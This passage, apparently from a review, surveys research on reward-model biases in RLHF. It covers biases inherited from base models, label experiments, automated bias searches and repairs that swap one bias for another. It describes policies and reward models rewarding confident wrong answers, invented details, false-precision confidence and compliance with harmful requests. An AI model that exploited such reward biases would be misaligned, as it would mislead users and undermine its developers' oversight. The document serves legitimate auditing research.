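Giving suspect labels less weight helps only if the labels are the source of the bias. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on human writing, which contains many of the habits of judgement that psychologists find in people. The reward model could therefore share a bias with its raters without having learned it from them. For example, the advantage on rules about obligations also appeared in a language model that had never been trained on raters' choices.

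One way to test this is to train reward models from different base models on the same labels. If the labels alone determine the scores, these reward models should agree.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" To find the one-token answers each model scores highest and lowest, they scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the one built on Llama to forms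 of "freedom".

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, turns this observation into a measurement. Psychologists distinguish agency, which is pursuing individual goals, from communion, which is forming and keeping relationships. They have validated lists of words for each, such as "success" and "ability" for agency and "family" and "friendship" for communion. The researchers ranked these words by reward score and took the median rank of each list, so the communion list is nearer the top when a reward model favours communion. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

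The ten reward models came from five developers.

| Developer | Built on Gemma 2 | Built on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Two versions, 27 billion parameters | One, 8 billion |
| nicolinho (QRM) | One, 27 billion | One, 8 billion |
| Ray2333 (GRM) | One, 2 billion | Two, 8 and 3 billion |
| LxzGordon (URM) | None | One, 8 billion |
| RLHFlow (ArmoRM) | None | One, 8 billion |

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, a Llama-based model would rank agency words higher than a Gemma-based one would about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the base model made no difference.

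The difference was clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In the Gemma-based models, these included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama-based models.

The ten reward models are not fully independent tests, because several share a developer and training data. Size could also explain some of the differences between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. The Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question was about the best or the worst thing, so they may score those words highly in any context.

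### The same difference before reward training

If the base model is responsible, the difference should exist before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues therefore ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as the answer. Llama leaned towards nouns about agency and Gemma towards nouns about communion, and the pattern again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The difference appeared in both the chat versions, from which developers usually build reward models, and the pretrained versions, before any chat training.

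They also looked for the words on which the two models differ most. In the calculations in earlier sections, training multiplied the probability of each answer by $e^{sr}$, where $r$ is the reward and $s$ the optimisation strength. The same rule also works in reverse. If one model gives an answer probability $p$ and another gives it $q$, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is proportional to $\ln(q/p)$, apart from a constant. This ratio can be huge for nonsense that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

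$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

If "freedom" has a probability of 10% in one model and 40% in the other, its weighted score is 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. A code fragment that is a thousand times as probable in the second model, but still has a probability of only one in a billion, scores almost zero.

Of the about 85,500 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest in the direction from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model, and the gap tended to be larger for larger models. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the difference among the ten reward models, although the 21 pairings test only two words and one question.

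### Identical labels, different scores

To hold the preference data constant, the researchers trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and comparisons for both. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed as scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based model. The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, while the human-rated part of the Skywork collection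 has only about 7,000.

Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough to remove the biases of other base models. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from the Llama-based ones at the largest amount of data. Two of the public reward models from Ray2333 also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too.

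Christian and colleagues leave open how a reward model inherits such a difference. One possibility is that the base models organize words differently. If "good" and "love" are close together in Gemma's internal representation, labels that teach the reward model to score good answers highly will also raise the score of "love". In Llama, the same labels might raise "freedom" more. Only comparisons between the two values would correct this, and ordinary preference data may contain few of them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of contrast for opinions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected answers usually took much the same position, and training on those datasets hardly changed the models' positions.

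The training experiments are strong evidence that labels alone don't determine a reward model's scores. They don't show that either reward model is biased, since the question about the greatest thing has no right answer and nobody told raters how to weigh freedom against love. But when two reward models trained on the same labels disagree, at least one must differ from what the raters would have chosen. The researchers also didn't train a policy, so whether a preference among one-word answers affects the choice between two full paragraphs of advice is unknown.

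The labels can also reflect a base model's influence. ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, supplied most of the labels in the Skywork collection. A Gemma-based reward model trained on that collection therefore learns partly from a Llama-based one. An auditor who assumed the labels came from people would attribute Llama's biases to human raters.

### Question framing, common words and identity groups

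The 2025 study also examined how the wording of the question affects the scores. Christian and colleagues matched tokens with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is. When they asked for the best thing, nine of the ten reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

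People show a similar framing effect. When asked which of two holidays they would prefer, they tend to pick the one with more attractive features. When asked which they would cancel, they may pick the same one because it also has more drawbacks. The researchers suggest that asking raters which answer is better, but never which is worse, could leave reward models insensitive to differences among bad answers. This is a guess about raters, since the experiment changed only the question put to the reward model. To test it, researchers would have to ask one group of raters which answer is better and another group which is worse, using the same pairs, and train a reward model on each group's choices.

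Common words also scored higher than rare ones. Because positive words tend to be more common, the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained statistically significant in two of the ten models for the best thing, five for the greatest and eight for the worst. They suspect that the base model's word probabilities affect the reward. If so, a reward model could favour typical phrasing even if its raters didn't.

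To compare reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 items. A reward model put two random items in the same order as the website's users about 65% of the time, while two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time.

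Some of the largest disagreements concerned identity groups. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the website's users but around 6,600th on average among the reward models. In the vocabulary search, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores as an answer to the greatest-thing question. In a search for longer answers with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions. This suggests that the model penalizes any mention of the group, whatever the answer implies about it.

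The researchers think this comes from training reward models to avoid harm. Names of groups often appear in hateful text, so they appear more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones. On this explanation, the reward model would learn to penalize the names even if raters judged every pair correctly. The base model could also have linked these names with hostile text before it was trained on any comparisons. The study doesn't separate these explanations, because it includes no reward models trained on data in which group names were equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

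### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design to find the source of 32 cognitive biases in language models. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models.

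To measure a bias, the researchers compared a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the second version for anchoring, for example, they first asked the model whether it intended to allocate more than 74%, and then what percentage it would choose. They converted the difference into a score between −1 and 1, so each model had a profile of 32 scores. The table shows the average distance between profiles when they grouped the models in different ways.

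| Models grouped by | Distance within a group | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The original OLMo and T5 chat models had opposite scores on two biases. On those biases, most of the new models kept the direction of their pretrained model, even after training on the other model's data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same grouping.

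The profiles do group by pretrained model, but only loosely, as they were just 12% further apart between pretrained models than within them. A more detailed analysis using separate scores for each scenario found that instruction data had a smaller but statistically significant effect. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the apparent effect of pretraining text could partly come from architecture. The study is indirect evidence about raters because its training data were example answers rather than comparisons.

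### Politeness during preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the preference data in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used situations from an earlier experiment with people. In one, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted, and the expert privately gives it one star out of five. The language model chose one of eight remarks for the expert to make, such as "terrible" or "not amazing".

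They then fitted a mathematical model of polite speech to these choices. It assumes that the speaker values each remark by

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

and is more likely to choose remarks with a higher $U$. The informational value, $U_{\text{inf}}$, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. The social value, $U_{\text{soc}}$, is the rating the listener will infer on average. The presentational value, $U_{\text{pre}}$, measures how well the remark shows the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights $\omega$ describe how much the speaker cares about each.

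In an invented example without the presentational value, a listener who hears "terrible" is 80% sure of one star and guesses 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" is 30% sure of one star and guesses 2 stars on average. With weights of 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, "terrible" has the higher value, at 0.20 against −0.24. With the weights reversed, "not amazing" has the higher value, at 1.04 against 0.77. Researchers can therefore infer a model's weights from its choices.

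The researchers trained two chat models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on two preference datasets (HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) with two methods (direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with a reward model). They measured the weights repeatedly during each of the eight runs, and the largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than HH-RLHF did, while HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout training, and training on the same data did not make the two models converge.

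These runs probably understate the influence of preference data. Before measuring anything, the researchers trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset, so their measurements missed some of the data's effect. All the reinforcement learning runs used ArmoRM as the reward model, whichever dataset they were meant to test, so only the four runs with direct preference optimization compared the two sets of labels. Only two of those four tested human choices, because UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

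### Controls for a claim of transfer

To show that a reward model learned a bias from raters, researchers need to vary the base model and the labels separately. The table gives invented figures for how much higher a reward model scores the biased answer in matched pairs.

| | Labels with the bias | Labels without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Base model B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Base model A has a gap of 0.9 when trained with the biased labels. The labels account for 0.4 of that, the difference between the columns, and the remaining 0.5 is there without them. Someone who tested only base model A with the biased labels might attribute the whole gap to the raters. If the difference between the columns depended heavily on the base model, the result for one base model would be a poor guide to others.

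Two base models may also be too few, because chance alone can make them differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same preference data. All 25 were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Those from the same run agreed more often. A gap between one Llama model and one Gemma model therefore doesn't prove that their training texts contain different values, although the 21 comparisons across sizes and versions make chance a less likely explanation.

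Experiments that alter preference labels are most informative when the answers stay the same, because any difference between the trained models must then come from the labels. In another part of their study, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. With direct preference optimization, the supporting labels strongly increased support for immigration in a model that already leaned that way, but the opposing labels moved the same model only part of the way to opposition. Reinforcement learning barely moved it in either direction, probably because training penalises departures from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes, so finding no transfer at one optimisation strength is weak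 evidence that none would occur at another.

Complete reversal is an extreme test. If a bias affects only some choices, researchers could instead correct the biased labels, as in the experiment proposed for the card task.

Measuring a bias before and after training shows how much of it the model already had. A language model produces no reward score before reward training, so researchers need a substitute, such as the probability it gives to each answer in a matched pair. For a policy, they also have to test each training stage separately. Bhatia and colleagues found that training a model to imitate example answers usually changed its expressed opinions quickly, and much more than later training on ordinary preference data did.

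The format of the test can also produce a false difference between base and chat models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured how often models gave up a correct answer when the prompt hinted at a wrong one. When they put the questions in chat format, four of six chat models appeared more suggestible than their base models. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to give up. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed for three of the four. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow such hints, and a difference in format might explain why the two papers disagree.

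Even a real increase after chat training may not come from raters. Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering questions without hints. In chat format, it gave in to hints at least as often as a model trained on all 939,000 examples. The attention heads responsible, the parts of the network that pass information between words, already existed in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B shared most of the heads involved in agreeing with users. In two other model families, the final stage of training increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. That stage rewards answers that a program can check, so raters who like agreement can't be the direct cause.

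Researchers should also reword their questions. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) counted OLMo 3 as having a favourite answer to a request, such as choosing a random butterfly, if it gave the same answer at least 20 times out of 30. The share of requests with a favourite answer rose from 17.8% in the pretrained model to 51.5% after all training. But when they placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, the share whose favourite answer survived rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. Most of the apparent growth therefore depended on the exact wording.

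Raters can also influence a pretrained model. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A bias in that base model could have started with the people who rated the earlier chat models' answers. To check this, researchers need a base model with public pretraining data, such as OLMo 3, so they can search the data for text written by chat models.

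## Methods for finding biases nobody has listed

All of these controls start from a bias that somebody already suspects, but researchers have also built methods that search for unexpected ones. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that a leading reward model often gives a higher score to text with three spaces between words.

### Why an overall score can hide a bias

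Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 80% of test pairs, except in relationship advice, where it overrates flattery and picks the better answer only 40% of the time. If relationship advice makes up 5% of the test, overall accuracy is 78%. A developer would hardly notice the two-point drop, even though the model gets most relationship questions wrong.

Opposite effects in two domains can also cancel out. A preference for long answers might raise accuracy by 5 points on research questions, where the longer answer is usually better, and lower it by 5 points on simple factual ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy stays the same. Measuring the preference directly doesn't help if the domains are pooled. If lists win 60% of the time in recipes and 40% in condolence letters, the average is 50%, the same as if there were no preference.

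Wang and colleagues found a real case in the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They tested seven formatting features on 512 varied prompts, and the model favoured only one, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

### Testing one feature across domains

A logistic regression can test whether a feature's effect differs between domains. Let $d$ be 1 if only answer A has the feature, −1 if only answer B has it, and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be 1 in the domain of interest and 0 elsewhere, and let $\ell$ be the difference in length. The model is

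$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{1-P(A \text{ preferred})} = \beta d + \delta\, d g + \gamma \ell.$$

The feature's effect is $\beta$ outside the domain and $\beta + \delta$ inside it. Researchers fit the model with and without $\delta$ and double the difference in log-likelihood. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on groups of raters and found that the preference for lists over prose varied with age, gender and education. The same test works with domains in place of groups.

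Small differences take a lot of data. Suppose that answers with the feature win 55% of the time in one domain and 50% in another. The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. To give the study an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors above it. The number of pairs needed in each domain is therefore

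$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times0.45 + 0.50\times0.50)}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature count towards this total. If one pair in ten qualifies, the researchers need 15,600 comparisons per domain. With 100 usable pairs in each domain, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 19 points.

Testing many features makes this harder. Testing 32 features in 10 domains takes 320 tests, and about 16 will be significant at the 5% level even if no real differences exist. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.78 standard errors and the number of pairs needed from 1,560 to about 4,250. Researchers should also retest their findings on new pairs, because the largest of 320 measured effects is probably an overestimate. Wang and colleagues did this with 17 candidate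 biases that had passed their earlier checks, and confirmed 10.

### Readable features in preference data

Movva and colleagues search the preference data itself for features. They turn both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit pushes each feature to stand for one recognizable difference, such as the use of emoji.

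In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the resulting values correlate significantly with the feature's own values. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

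The first two steps don't use the raters' choices. They show which preferences a dataset could reveal, because if the answers being compared never differ in some respect, the raters' choices can't reveal a bias toward or against it. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions for starting conversations, but PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ in values and specific suggestions.

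The table shows some of the preferences the researchers found, as changes in win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
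| Community Alignment | Optimism without criticism (+12) | Emphasis on environmental sustainability (−34) |

Some preferences changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. A developer who mixes these datasets therefore trains on conflicting labels. The reversals don't show that the same people judge differently in different domains, because the datasets differ in their prompts, answers, raters and instructions.

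The result for sustainability illustrates how a domain-specific bias could arise from reasonable choices. Three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the published examples, users ask about topics such as outfits for a formal event, and one answer lectures them on sustainable fashion, so it makes sense to reject that answer. But a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even in questions where it matters.

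Chatbot Arena voters had often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused it, and the researchers tested whether a reward model would learn this preference. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the original votes, it scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas. Only the labels had changed, so the reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers from the original votes.

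To check the features, the researchers compared them with the explanations some Community Alignment participants wrote for their choices. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive ones. In predicting choices, the features also improved on chance by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. In HH-RLHF the figure was only 30%, which leaves much of what drives the choices there unexplained.

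The method's main weakness for finding domain-specific biases is that it derives features from the answers without the prompts, so opposite preferences in two domains would average out. Adding the domain term $\delta$ to the final regression could address this. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the method would miss biases in judging mathematics or code. A small feature set can also miss rare features, since in Community Alignment 32 features yielded 24 distinct ones and 128 yielded 72.

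### Principles that reproduce the labels

In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers by following a set of written principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from labels to principles. A language model reads one comparison at a time and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. For every pair, a language model then picks the answer that best fits each principle, or marks the principle as not applicable. The constitution is made up of the best few principles among those that match the labels more often than not and apply to at least 10% of pairs.

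The researchers looked for biases by generating 400 candidate principles and skipping the final filter. They picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the labels agreed with three of these principles in the comparisons where each applied. AlpacaEval is a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people.

| Prefer the answer that | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
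|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| puts neutrality above information | too few | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The opposite results for neutrality fit Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM participants liked a neutral tone. The result for length is less informative than it seems, because the language model applied "overly lengthy" to 97% of pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It was probably just marking the longer answer, padded or not.

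The researchers tested the method on artificial labels with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and it recovered principles close to those rules. They also reversed the AlpacaEval labels and derived a constitution from 324 of the reversed comparisons. A model that followed it matched 61% of new reversed labels, compared with 34% for a model told only to pick the best answer. On the original labels, following a constitution brought no real improvement because the language model already shared most of the raters' preferences. Matching the labels is therefore a weak test of a constitution when the model would have chosen the same answers without it.

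The standard filter can exclude domain-specific biases because it requires a principle to apply to at least 10% of pairs. If relationship advice makes up 5% of a dataset, a principle that applies only there fails the filter, however strongly it affects the choices. Several constitutions may also fit the same labels equally well.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking each method's ten strongest features on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. No feature from Inverse Constitutional AI captured the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. But each method found features that the other missed, and those from Inverse Constitutional AI tended to be broader.

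Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to reward models at OpenAI. They train a language model to write rubrics that let an AI judge reproduce a reward model's choices. One rubric for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences rewarded concrete output even with minor inaccuracies, and rewarded accepting the user's premise. The rubric for a reward model trained on experts' preferences penalized invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, which may explain part of the difference. A third reward model, for web pages, favoured an attractive page with broken buttons. The researchers acknowledge that a single rubric per domain can be too coarse. The rubrics matched only about 76% of the choices made by the ordinary users' reward model, so they could miss biases confined to a few kinds of prompt.

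### Changing answers to test the reasons for a score

A search can also start from the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues chose 20 topics and had language models write prompts for each. They sampled answers, scored them with the Skywork reward model, and asked a language model what the high-scoring answers had in common. Other models rewrote answers with and without each suggested feature. The researchers kept the features that raised the reward model's scores but made answers worse according to an AI judge, generated variations on them, and repeated the test.

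The discovery about spaces began with a typo in one sampled answer, which prompted the suggestion that the reward model favored typos. It didn't, but a later variation on that suggestion, extra spacing, raised the score. The effect appeared for many conversational topics but not all. On questions about made-up events, adding specific invented details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, while the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

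To check what the search misses, the researchers planted known biases in a reward model. The search found a planted bias most reliably when its feature appeared in only some of the sampled answers, so it can easily overlook a rare feature. It would also miss any bias that the AI judge shares. Some biases it does find, such as the preference for triple spaces, seem unlikely to have come from human raters.

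He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain individual scores:

1. GPT-4o compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and writes possible reasons for the difference. A smaller model, the explainer, learns to imitate these reasons.
2. The explainer suggests several reasons for new pairs. For each reason, another model adds the behaviour to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one.
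3. The reward model scores the altered answers. A reason passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to favour reasons that pass over reasons that fail.

The researchers identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. Some were familiar, such as padding and assertive wording. A less obvious one was precise-sounding uncertainty, such as claiming "roughly 80–90% confidence" in an estimate. This can make an answer seem well calibrated when the numbers have no basis.

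Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' reasons passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would pass both by chance.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a reason is right, either. In one example, the question is why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that open with a direct answer. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the low-scoring response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But that response had confusingly suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also made it more accurate. The test also compares an original with a rewrite, rather than two rewrites as in the matched pairs for jargon, so it doesn't control for the effects of rewriting itself.

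He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the discovered features. For the Mistral model, accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered biases account for only a small part of the improvement. A sample of 50 pairs is also too small to cover rare domains reliably. If a domain makes up 2% of the prompts, the sample has a 36% chance of missing it entirely.

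Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also work without a list of features. They use the reward model itself to guide the search for answers it scores wrongly.

### Reward models with readable internal features

Developers can also build a reward model whose score is easier to take apart. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a Llama model and compute the reward directly from its features:

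$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in an answer and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4o reads texts that activate each feature and gives the feature a name, such as "ethical considerations". A developer who finds an unwanted feature can change its weight without affecting answers in which the feature is absent. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a similar model. One of its features most relevant to truthfulness responds to untrue remarks, and another responds to jokes and pranks.

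An auditor could compare how much each feature contributes to the reward in different domains. But a feature's name is only a summary. A feature called "ethical considerations" might respond to moral vocabulary whether or not the reasoning is good, so the auditor would still need to test it on altered answers.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Once developers find a bias, they usually try to suppress it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can push a policy towards a different bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The table compares the results under this penalty with the results under no penalty, each averaged over four training runs.

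| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall, so a test limited to those would have missed the harm. The policy's tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly.

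Length and confidence are linked because expressing doubt takes words. When reward falls by 8 points per 100 tokens, dropping a 12-token hedge gains almost one point, even if hedging itself has no effect on the score. However, stated confidence rose only slightly, and some of the lost accuracy may come from having less room to work out an answer.

Other features may be linked in particular domains. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 model answers to Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore reward siding with the user in personal advice, although the training run didn't test this.

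### Why a fixed set of answers can't always predict training

Developers usually check a repair by scoring a fixed set of answers, which may not be enough. In an invented example, a policy can give three kinds of answer: careful short ones (quality 1, reward score 1), long ones (quality 0.5, score 2), and short, confidently wrong ones (quality 0, score 1.5). A repair for length bias lowers the score of long answers from 2 to 0 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so the confidently wrong answers now score highest.

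Two policies each start with 50% long answers. Nearly all of the first policy's other answers are careful, while most of the second policy's other answers are confidently wrong. The table uses the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with an optimisation strength of 2.

| | Confidently wrong at the start | Confidently wrong after training, original → repaired | Average quality after training, original → repaired |
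|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1% | 0.6% → 4.6% | 0.55 → 0.90 |
| Second policy | 40% | 22% → 87% | 0.40 → 0.11 |

The same repair greatly improves the first policy and ruins the second. A fixed test could show that the reward model scores confident errors above careful answers. But its results would be the same for both policies, so they couldn't show which one the repair would harm.

Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They distinguish four outcomes of a repair:

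- Success: quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes.
- Contaminated success: quality rises but another unwanted feature changes too.
- Substitution: another unwanted feature changes and quality doesn't rise.
- Overcorrection: quality falls without any such change.

They constructed four starting policies with the same reward model, the same repair and the same value for any score computed on a fixed set of answers, yet training leads each policy to a different one of these outcomes. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The theorem means that no fixed test can guarantee that a repair will work for every policy, though fixed tests can still be useful.

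The researchers also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. On a set of general requests, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but this pooled figure hid two problems. Among answers to the same prompt, the four best reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter answers before the correction. On school maths, all five favoured longer answers.

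### What an audit has to measure

An audit of a repair therefore needs to include policies trained with and without it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families, with either best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. They also recommend reporting correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, even when the repair targets only one of these. In their review of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported enough to rule out the substitution of one bias for another. Twelve showed that the policy improved but didn't measure enough other features.

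The audit should also report the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doesn't change accuracy on test pairs but has the same effect on training as doubling the optimisation strength.

To find domain-specific biases, researchers need all these figures for each domain, because confidence could rise in medical advice and fall in fiction. Detecting a rise in the share of confident answers from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 answers from each policy in each domain, or 31,200 for two policies and ten domains. Language models can write and classify that many answers cheaply. Judging their quality is much harder in personal advice, where the human judges may share the bias.

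Even a thorough audit can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. To look for substitution among other features, researchers could apply the method of Movva and colleagues to pairs of answers, one from a policy trained before the repair and one from a policy trained after it. They would label each pair by which policy wrote which answer instead of which answer a rater preferred. The strongest features in the regression would then be the habits that the repair changed most, including any that the audit didn't measure.
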